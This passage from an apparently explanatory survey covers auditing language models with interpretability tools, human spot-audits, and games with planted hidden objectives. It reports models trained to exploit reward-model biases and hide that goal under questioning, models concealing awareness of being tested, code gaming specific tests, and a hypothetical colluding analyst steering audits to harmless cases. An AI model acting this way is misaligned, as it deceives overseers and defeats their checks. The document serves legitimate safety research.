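In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the NLA and the SAE disagreed, and the NLA's explanation was correct. The researchers trained both on the same general text and at the same layer, but the NLA had the advantage of starting from the target's own weights. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting flaws in the grading. An auditor who accepted only claims that both methods supported would have rejected the correct explanation.

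Different methods can also fail together. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that researchers trained to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The researchers used the symbol to label each conversation and tried to predict that label from earlier activations with ten probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None of the three approaches predicted it reliably.

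The researchers built all three tools on the original Qwen model, which may be one reason the tools failed together. The activations they read may also have contained little information about whether the symbol would appear. In either case, an auditor who got the same negative result from all three would have had little reason to feel reassured.

### Who settles a disagreement?

When two analysts disagree about a rare warning, asking a third model and going with the majority can be worse than having no third model. Suppose each analyst misses 20% of problems, independently of the others, and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless transcripts.

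| Rule | Problems missed | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate if either of two analysts reports a problem | 4% | 9.8% |
| Investigate if at least two of three report it | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The majority rule saves a lot of work, but partly by overruling analysts that were right. An auditor looking for a dangerous hidden goal should probably skip the rule and accept the extra false alarms.

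A model that judges the two accounts on their merits has its own biases. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. A judge that would make the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they couldn't recognise right answers to questions they got wrong.

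Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). If one analyst reports a suspicion and the other doesn't, a judge that shares the second analyst's blind spot may dismiss the report as a confabulation. *Three Ceilings* cites a study by Pombal and colleagues, which found that using several judges reduces a model's preference for its own work but doesn't remove it.

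The judge's instructions can also affect the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted a grader from earlier research to score their agents' audit reports. They found that it gave too little credit to reports that correctly identified the hidden motive from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added an instruction to count evidence from the internals.

More complex ways of combining votes don't solve the problem. Kohli tried established methods that give more weight to better judges. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting rule before applying it to new cases. When they carried their selection method over to eight new datasets, it selected an ordinary majority vote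 every time.

For activation analysts, the trusted examples would have to be cases where researchers already know what the analyst should report. Even then, a rule that works well for secret words might work badly for hidden goals, because the analysts' shared blind spots may differ between the two.

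## What can human spot-audits establish?

In a spot-audit, people check a small sample of the analyst's output by hand. This adds a judge that isn't a language model, but people can only catch faults that appear in the sample and that they can recognise. Spot-audits are therefore good at measuring common, visible errors but poor at finding rare ones. They also can't directly test a claim about what the target model believed.

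### What a person can check

An explanation's claims about the input text are the easiest to check. For example, a reviewer can check the claim that a passage cites a certain Korean chronicle by searching the passage for the citation.

A reviewer can also compare a feature's label with example texts, but most human studies show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. As Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), this doesn't test whether other inputs that fit the label also activate the neuron. For the feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", every text the reviewer saw would contain "stop", so the label "the word stop" would pass. The reviewer also needs to see "stop" in other contexts.

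If the analyst is an agent, people can read its experiment log. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that proposes what a component of a network does, plans a test, runs code and decides whether the result supports its idea. They tested it with four language models on 84 small networks whose workings they knew. The stronger models' ideas usually fitted their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed or ideas the agent neither confirmed nor rejected. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

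A reviewer can spot many of these problems without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the code ran and whether the test could have produced evidence against the agent's hypothesis. The reviewer can also compare the log with the final report to see, for example, whether the agent left out NLA explanations about a hidden goal, even without knowing why.

A reviewer can't determine from the text or the log what the target model believed, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unobservable. If an explanation describes Claude as suspecting a test, the reviewer can judge whether the prompt looks like one. But Claude might suspect a test when the prompt is realistic, or fail to suspect one when it's artificial. It is just as hard for a reviewer to notice that an explanation has left out a hidden goal.

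### How many explanations to read

Let q be the share of explanations that are faulty. If a reviewer reads n of them at random and recognises every fault, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Fault rate | Chance of finding a fault in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

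An auditor who checks 300 explanations and finds no faults can say only that the fault rate is probably below about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. If the rate were 1%, about one such audit in 20 would still find no faults. For n explanations checked with no faults found, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. In a 10,000-token transcript with one explanation per token, a 1% rate would mean 100 faulty explanations.

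Reading more explanations soon takes a lot of time. The three experts who used DECODE, a feature-reviewing tool built by Kim and colleagues, averaged between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement. At a minute each, 300 explanations take five hours and 30,000 take 500 hours.

Random sampling works well for common errors. If about 70% of an NLA's claims are false, a random sample of 300 will usually measure that rate to within five or six percentage points. But an analyst that misdescribes only the activations related to a hidden goal may be wrong once in 10,000 explanations, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss the error.

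The formula also assumes that the explanations are independent, which they aren't if they come from the same few conversations. Suppose the fault occurs in one conversation in 100. An auditor who reads 30 explanations from each of ten conversations has about a 10% chance of including an affected conversation. Reading one explanation from each of 300 conversations raises that chance to 95%, although the auditor may still read an explanation of a token that doesn't show the fault.

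Reviewers also miss some of the faults they read. If they recognise only half, the 95% in the table falls to 78%. If they can't recognise a kind of fault at all, such as a plausible but false claim about a belief, a larger sample won't help them find it.

False alarms are also a problem. Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid online raters were wrong 13% of the time, even about clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose one explanation in 100 is faulty, and a reviewer flags 13% of the sound explanations and misses 13% of the faulty ones. Only about 6% of the explanations they flag will be faulty, so several people would have to check each one.

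An auditor can measure how reliable the reviewers are by mixing in cases with known answers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) did this with 102 texts. Most were written by a language model to match a feature but had failed to activate it. The researchers added some texts that did activate the feature and some written for an unrelated feature, without telling the reviewers which were which.

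The raters called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples. They said the same of only 83% of the texts that did activate the feature, so the remaining fifth of the failed texts were not necessarily poor. In a spot-audit, the auditor could check the reviewers by planting false claims in some explanations and counting how many they catch.

### Choosing where to look

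To find rare faults, an auditor can concentrate on the explanations most likely to contain them. Suppose ten of 100,000 explanations are faulty. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including at least one of them. If a quick screen flags 1,000 explanations as risky, including six of the faulty ones, and the auditor reads 200 flagged explanations and 100 others, the chance rises to about 74%. But if the screen flags none of the faulty explanations, the chance falls to 1%, which is worse than with a random sample.

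A risk-directed sample can still give a fair estimate of the overall fault rate if the auditor weights the results. In this example, the reviewer reads one in five of the flagged explanations and one in 990 of the others, so each fault found counts as five in the first group and 990 in the second.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this technique, called importance sampling, to check labels for neurons in an image model. A small random set of images may contain no example of a rare concept, so they favoured images that activated the neuron strongly and that a lightweight model predicted would contain the concept. This matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth as many images. That reduction applies to measuring how well a label fits. For finding a rare deception, the reduction would depend on how well the screen worked.

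The screen could favour high-stakes conversations, or explanations that two analysts disagree on. Part of the sample should still be random, in case there are faults where the auditor didn't expect them. One of the DECODE experts suggested a similar safeguard, a random sample of the features the automatic labeller was confident about.

The analyst should not choose which cases humans audit. A colluding analyst would pick harmless ones, and an honest analyst can't direct people to a blind spot it doesn't know it has. The analyst's stated confidence is also a poor guide to which cases to check, since activation oracles' confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

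An agent can also end up choosing the sample without anyone intending it, if reviewers check only the explanations quoted in its report. The auditor should draw the sample from the full log, and only after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take extra care over the explanations that will be checked.

### What the agreement figures validate

Since people can read so little, researchers mostly use them to check an automatic grader, which then grades everything else. The resulting agreement figures measure how well the grader matches human judgments, not how often the analyst is right.

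In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on suspicion of tests, a grader decided whether each NLA explanation expressed suspicion or merely described the task. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader classifies explanations much as they do, but no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was suspicious, because agreement could have been just as high if the NLA had invented the suspicions.

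Even as a measure of the grader, the figure needs careful interpretation, because one flag among 50 explanations was enough to count a transcript as suspicious. A grader that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless explanations would flag 78% of harmless transcripts. But this grader flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It must therefore wrongly flag far fewer than 3% of the explanations for that kind of text.

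For the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers froze the grading rubric once its grades matched their own on 22 reports, then applied it to every run, so they couldn't later adjust it to favour one tool. But a match on the reports used for tuning doesn't show how well the rubric works on new ones. Even perfect agreement on 22 new reports would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 13%.

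*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports 81% agreement between people and its judge of feature descriptions. This figure comes from one person, who compared 100 pairs of descriptions and either chose the better one in each pair or called a tie. The person and the judge gave the same verdict on 64 pairs and preferred opposite descriptions in only three. The 81% includes partial credit for near misses, such as a tie that the judge scored as a slight preference.

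A second human check in the same paper, of 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, is more informative about the analyst. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. In 43.5%, the reference label was wrong or ambiguous, and in 11% the judge was wrong. The remaining 18% or so involved features that activate too rarely to describe well. In one case of a wrong reference label, the feature was labeled as being about technical terms, but it responded to contrasts such as "rather than", and the explainer had described it correctly.

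A single agreement figure can make a grader look better than it is. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), a language model and three psychologists judged whether each of 723 features controlled a personality trait. The model accepted 103 (75%) of the 138 features that the psychologists accepted, which the paper counts as a sign that the model is a useful assistant. But the model accepted 286 features in total, so the psychologists rejected 64% of its choices. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, works out to about 0.31. In the final procedure, a psychologist checked the model's labels and a panel of three settled the uncertain cases.

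*C²R* (2026) reports that people and GPT-5-mini agreed on 97.3% of their predictions about when features would activate, but the scores based on those predictions correlated at only 0.74. This can happen when most answers are an easy "no" and the few difficult ones determine the score.

Some graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *RouterInterp* (2026) found no significant difference between the two rates of agreement, though the study was small. In the study by Khan and colleagues, two people rated descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 with each other and 0.76 with the language-model judges.

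The value of a spot-audit also depends on what the annotators saw and what they had to decide. The judge in *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified how features changed a model's writing. It found 98% of the effects that a human annotator found, and the annotator accepted 90% of the effects the judge reported. But the annotator could see the judge's note on each case, which may have encouraged agreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators agreed with the system's pass-or-fail verdicts on 38 and 37 of 40 feature interpretations, but they were rating plausibility, and a plausible interpretation can be wrong.

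### Fluent explanations can win reviewers over

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on AI answers they couldn't easily check. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table shows the share of answers they accepted, calculated from the paper's figures.

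| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but the figures support a weaker claim. One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, and most of the increase was in right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53% to 58%, which could be chance because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Arguments both for and against an answer helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summary of the reasoning also helped with both, but less. These differences are also small for groups of this size.

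Explanations may help even less when people can work out the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge answers to maths problems. The students were right 84% of the time without the model's justification and 81% with it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training on people's preferences makes wrong answers more convincing, this time with language models as the raters. They looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted before seeing a justification. For one model, seeing the justification let the raters catch 72% of these before preference training and 60% after it. If developers trained an analyst to write explanations that reviewers approve of, its mistakes might also become harder to catch.

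People may not notice when AI-written explanations sway them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), these explanations were associated with poorer detection of AI errors, although participants didn't report trusting them more than the other supporting material. So an auditor can't rely on asking reviewers whether they were swayed.

Easy access to evidence seems to help people judge explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could open two evidence passages for each claim. Explanations didn't make them rely too heavily on the model, and they often used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

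A reviewer checking claims about the text can do the same by reading the text before the explanation. A claim about what the target model believed can't be checked against the text, so the reviewer is more like someone judging an exam answer they can't work out themselves. Asking another model to argue that the explanation is wrong might help, as the arguments for and against seemed to help, but none of these studies tried that with explanations of activations.

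## Do the explanations survive experiments and known answers?

Researchers can use experiments to test a claim about what a model believed, even though nobody can look up the answer. They can change the activation that the claim describes and see whether the model behaves differently, or plant a hidden property in a model and see whether an analyst finds it. Language models still do some of the grading, but the result depends on how the model under study behaves or on an answer that researchers already know.

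### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such an experiment to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end its couplet with "rabbit". They took the NLA's explanation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited explanation into two activations. The difference between them, Δ, should represent a change of plan from rabbit to mouse, so the researchers added it to the model's real activation h at the line break:

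h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · (Δ / ‖Δ‖)

The number α sets the strength of the push. At 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". One line compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, including one that ended with a bracketed note about humour.

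This is good evidence that the verbalizer and the reconstructor were not using a private code for these words. If they had used "mouse" to mean something else, the push would have produced something else. The result is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", because a push towards mice might make a model write about mice regardless of what it had planned.

The experiment also tests only the words the researchers edited. The invented line about a white jacket was in both versions of the explanation, so most of its effect cancels out in Δ. An explanation can therefore pass this test even if most of its other claims are false.

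In a stricter version of the test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation. Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme, but Claude Haiku 3.5 changed its rhyme when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may have been reading a layer that matters less for the rhyme, or its reconstruction may have been too inaccurate to replace the real activation.

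Another experiment avoided the problem with "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of one token in the system prompt, averaged the five differences, and added the result to the activation at that token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when the activation was shifted in a random direction, and it always gave a number.

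Here the edit changed what the model apparently took the rule to be, and its choice of number changed to match. This fits the claim that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But a random direction is a weak control. Pushing the model towards the general idea of punishment might also make it follow the user's request more closely, whatever it believed about even numbers. The model's behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

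### Finding the cause in the training data

When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the researchers could check the explanations against its training data. The word "vodka" in the prompt could have explained the Russian, but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data included translated prompts paired with untranslated responses, and then found such examples.

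That fault is so specific that finding it would be a strange coincidence if the explanations were pure invention. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

An NLA also helped trace another oddity to the training data. Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a maths problem although its own working kept producing 24. It had memorised the problem with a wrong answer. In this case, the researchers had suspected memorisation before they used the NLA.

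It is less clear that anyone needed an NLA to come up with these ideas. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA paper, without their causes, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The models' training data ended before the NLA paper came out, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

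| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the rigged calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. The result doesn't show that the NLA's explanations are false, but a correct idea from an NLA isn't strong evidence that the idea came from the activations, since a language model could often have guessed it without them. An auditor who can already think of the likely causes needs a tool that picks the right one, which is harder than suggesting candidates.

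### Making a situation look more or less like a test

Training files can't show whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed in the same direction.

The first analysis compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The explanations showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any. Anthropic's announcement gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a well-known set of coding problems), 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

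An NLA could produce this pattern just by recognising what tests look like. On SWE-bench Verified, some explanations named the benchmark. A model can recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that someone is testing it.

The researchers next had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Suspicion in the explanations fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This experiment has the same weakness, because the rewriting also removed the exam format from the text.

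For the last change, the researchers altered Opus 4.6's activations and left the prompts alone. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the level of suspicion in the explanations, and subtracting it lowered that level. In three evaluations from an earlier audit, the more they subtracted, the less suspicion the model also expressed in its own words.

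Adding the difference shows only that the NLA can report a concept that researchers put into the activations. Subtracting it is more informative, because the explanations mentioned testing less even though the prompt still looked like a test. The explanations must therefore depend partly on the activations, not just on the prompt.

All three comparisons still assume that the change affected the model's belief as intended. If the realistic prompts did not fool Opus 4.6, the drop in suspicion reported by the NLA was an error, and the experiment would not reveal it.

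### Finding a motive that researchers planted

Auditing games don't need this assumption, because researchers know what they planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created the hidden-motive model that the NLA audit later targeted. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of a human judge. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of those biases.

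The remaining five biases tested whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. It exploited those five too, along with new biases described in a news article in its prompt. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it to hide this objective under hostile questioning.

Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, and the team that could only chat with the model didn't. But all three successful teams relied on finding the documents about the biases. The fastest team used an SAE to find them, and Marks and colleagues showed that a simpler search by meaning would have worked as well.

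Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could succeed without those documents. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited recognised flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's announcement, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

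This is real evidence that an NLA can bring out a hidden motive, but most runs with an NLA still failed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of such a motive, and an agent finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One run that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 8.6%. If the motive exists, ten independent runs have an 80% chance of finding it at least once. But in a real audit, the auditor would have ten different reports and no grader who knew which was right.

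SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE only when its training text included the invented documents, and this time the training text didn't include them.

The NLA also did little to help agents find more odd habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit to the underlying motive. It gave no benefit to agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than agents with access to all of the training data, which tended to look for the problem in the later stages of training.

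### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Testing a tool on one target gives little evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that showed it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

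An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. This tool had another model write many text openings, had the target continue them, and gave the agent the results.

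Tools that read or alter activations had a much smaller effect, which depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The table shows the average change from adding one of five such tools, including activation oracles and SAEs.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Copying discreet answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Copying discreet answers | About 0 |
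| Documents | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

These averages understate the better tools, because one of the five did harm. It steered the target towards honesty, which often made the target claim faults it didn't have and sent the agent after false leads. Activation oracles were among the strongest of the five, beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. On one target, trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that didn't read activations. The benchmark didn't include NLAs.

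Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence doesn't always lead to the right answer. One target wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An audit can therefore fail even when the analyst describes the activations correctly.

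Researchers call models like these model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on how researchers make the models. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

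Activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average when the researchers had trained the quirk into the model directly. The researchers then distilled these models by training new ones on their ordinary-looking outputs. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but the success rate fell to 16.3%.

Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the gap. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the original training data leaves a mark on a model that makes its quirk easier to spot. A model trained only on another model's ordinary replies wouldn't pick up that mark.

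The researchers also added quirks during part of a model's original training, rather than afterwards, to imitate how they might arise in normal development. Oracles succeeded only 10.8% of the time with these versions. The best results generally required comparing the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor may not have. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones with more dangerous behaviours could give different results.

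*How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that training on a narrow set of examples can also damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural. An analyst may then succeed partly because the model is damaged. To limit the damage, the paper recommends blending the trained model's weights with the original ones.

Success in an auditing game shows that a tool can find a hidden behaviour under some conditions, but it doesn't give auditors a detection rate they can apply to a model whose problem arose by accident.

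### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. It found the case in which Gemma-3-27B misread some code because of the names "max" and "min".

CHIVE works in four steps:

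1. Collect 30 responses from the target to each of several thousand prompts.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, pick out unexpected behaviour, and write a fixed yes-or-no question that detects it, such as whether the response gives the wrong range.
3. Have an agent make 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, collect 30 new responses and count how many show the behaviour.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion, and keep only well-supported cases.

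The researchers then turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. In the Gemma case, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim was true.

The wide gap between the thresholds protects against chance differences. If a behaviour occurs half of the time, a rate measured from 30 responses has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13. An edit with no effect could easily seem to change the rate by 10 or 15 points, but a 50-point change is almost four standard errors.

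A language model still answers the yes-or-no question for each response, but the question is fixed, and the correct label for a claim depends on what the target did rather than on whether anyone found an explanation convincing.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with the conversation alone, and again with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. With the oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question. With the NLA or the SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens per use and received explanations or labelled features for them. It couldn't run the edit, because that would have revealed the answer.

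If the tools' explanations captured why the target behaved as it did, they should have improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The measure is again separation, this time between true and false claims.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
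|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either, even when it reasoned before answering.

The researchers tried hard to find a set-up in which the tools would help, but none of their changes made a difference. They varied the number of tool uses and tokens, removed the filters they had used to select good claims, and gave the predictor every NLA explanation of a short conversation at once. They also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the instructions for each tool.

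The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one of the failures, from an earlier run, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were on the right subject and mentioned many famous streamers, but they misled the predictor about the cause. It concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name, and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%. Changing the default did stop the behaviour.

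The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour itself, but rarely said that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims for which the edit did change the behaviour. The explanations that the predictor read stated the causal link for only three of them (0.6%). Checking every token of the conversation raised the figure to 1.2%.

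Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

### Why auditing games give better results

These results are compatible because an auditor can find a model's secret without knowing how it affects the model. When a model hiding the word "moon" answers a question about cookery, nothing in the conversation explains why an NLA would mention the moon, so an auditor can find the secret by flagging anything that doesn't belong in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why simple strategies work well on planted behaviours.

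The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt. If an explanation of Gemma's activations mentions parameter names and ranges, that is unsurprising, because the code is about those things. The reader needs to know which of the many relevant details caused the mistake, and the explanations almost never include that.

The Russian replies fall between the two. Nobody planted that behaviour, but it came from a fault in a particular set of training examples, which may be why it was as visible as a planted quirk. "Russian" also stood out because it had little to do with the English prompt. An NLA is therefore more likely to help an auditor find something unrelated to a conversation than to explain why one familiar detail mattered more than another.

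The null result has two limits. CHIVE keeps only behaviours whose cause a simple edit can expose, which are the cases where an auditor least needs an interpretability tool. Some of the remaining errors may also be impossible to avoid without running the edit, so nobody knows how much improvement was possible.

Karvonen and colleagues consider the result a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed what it did. The activations may not contain the cause of a behaviour, which would fit Bazzani and Mossing's suspicion that activations contain little about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Or they may contain it, and better training could teach a verbalizer to report it. CHIVE's experiments could supply the training examples.

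### Reproducing published findings

Researchers can also test an agent on a question that human experts have already answered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this with six published studies of circuits, which are small groups of components that work together on a task. One circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It consists of 18 attention heads, which are components that bring in information from other tokens.

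An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied one component at a time, designing its own prompts and experiments, and then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 compared the agent's descriptions with the experts'. The agent and the one-shot system, which interpreted a fixed batch of results, both did fairly well. But agreement with the experts turned out to be a poor measure of whether either system had investigated anything.

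Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked about the GPT-2 circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group did. This would have been easy to miss during the investigation, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. Its answers were also imperfect, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of remembering the study but could still guess something close to the published account.

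To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

A system working entirely from memory would do as well at α = 1 as at α = 0. Both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so they were using the evidence. At lower values they lost little, perhaps because they filled the gaps from memory or could still detect the real pattern through the noise. The same test would be useful in an audit. If an agent writes much the same report after someone scrambles the activations, the report doesn't depend on them.

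Some of the experts' answers were also unreliable. One study described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader relying on the published label would have marked the agent down for noticing a real problem.

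### Swapping components

The paper proposes a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers exchange the weights in two parts, first those that determine which tokens a head reads from and then those that determine what it copies. Each time, they measure how far the model's predictions for the next token move:

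distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping where they read + change from swapping what they copy)

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

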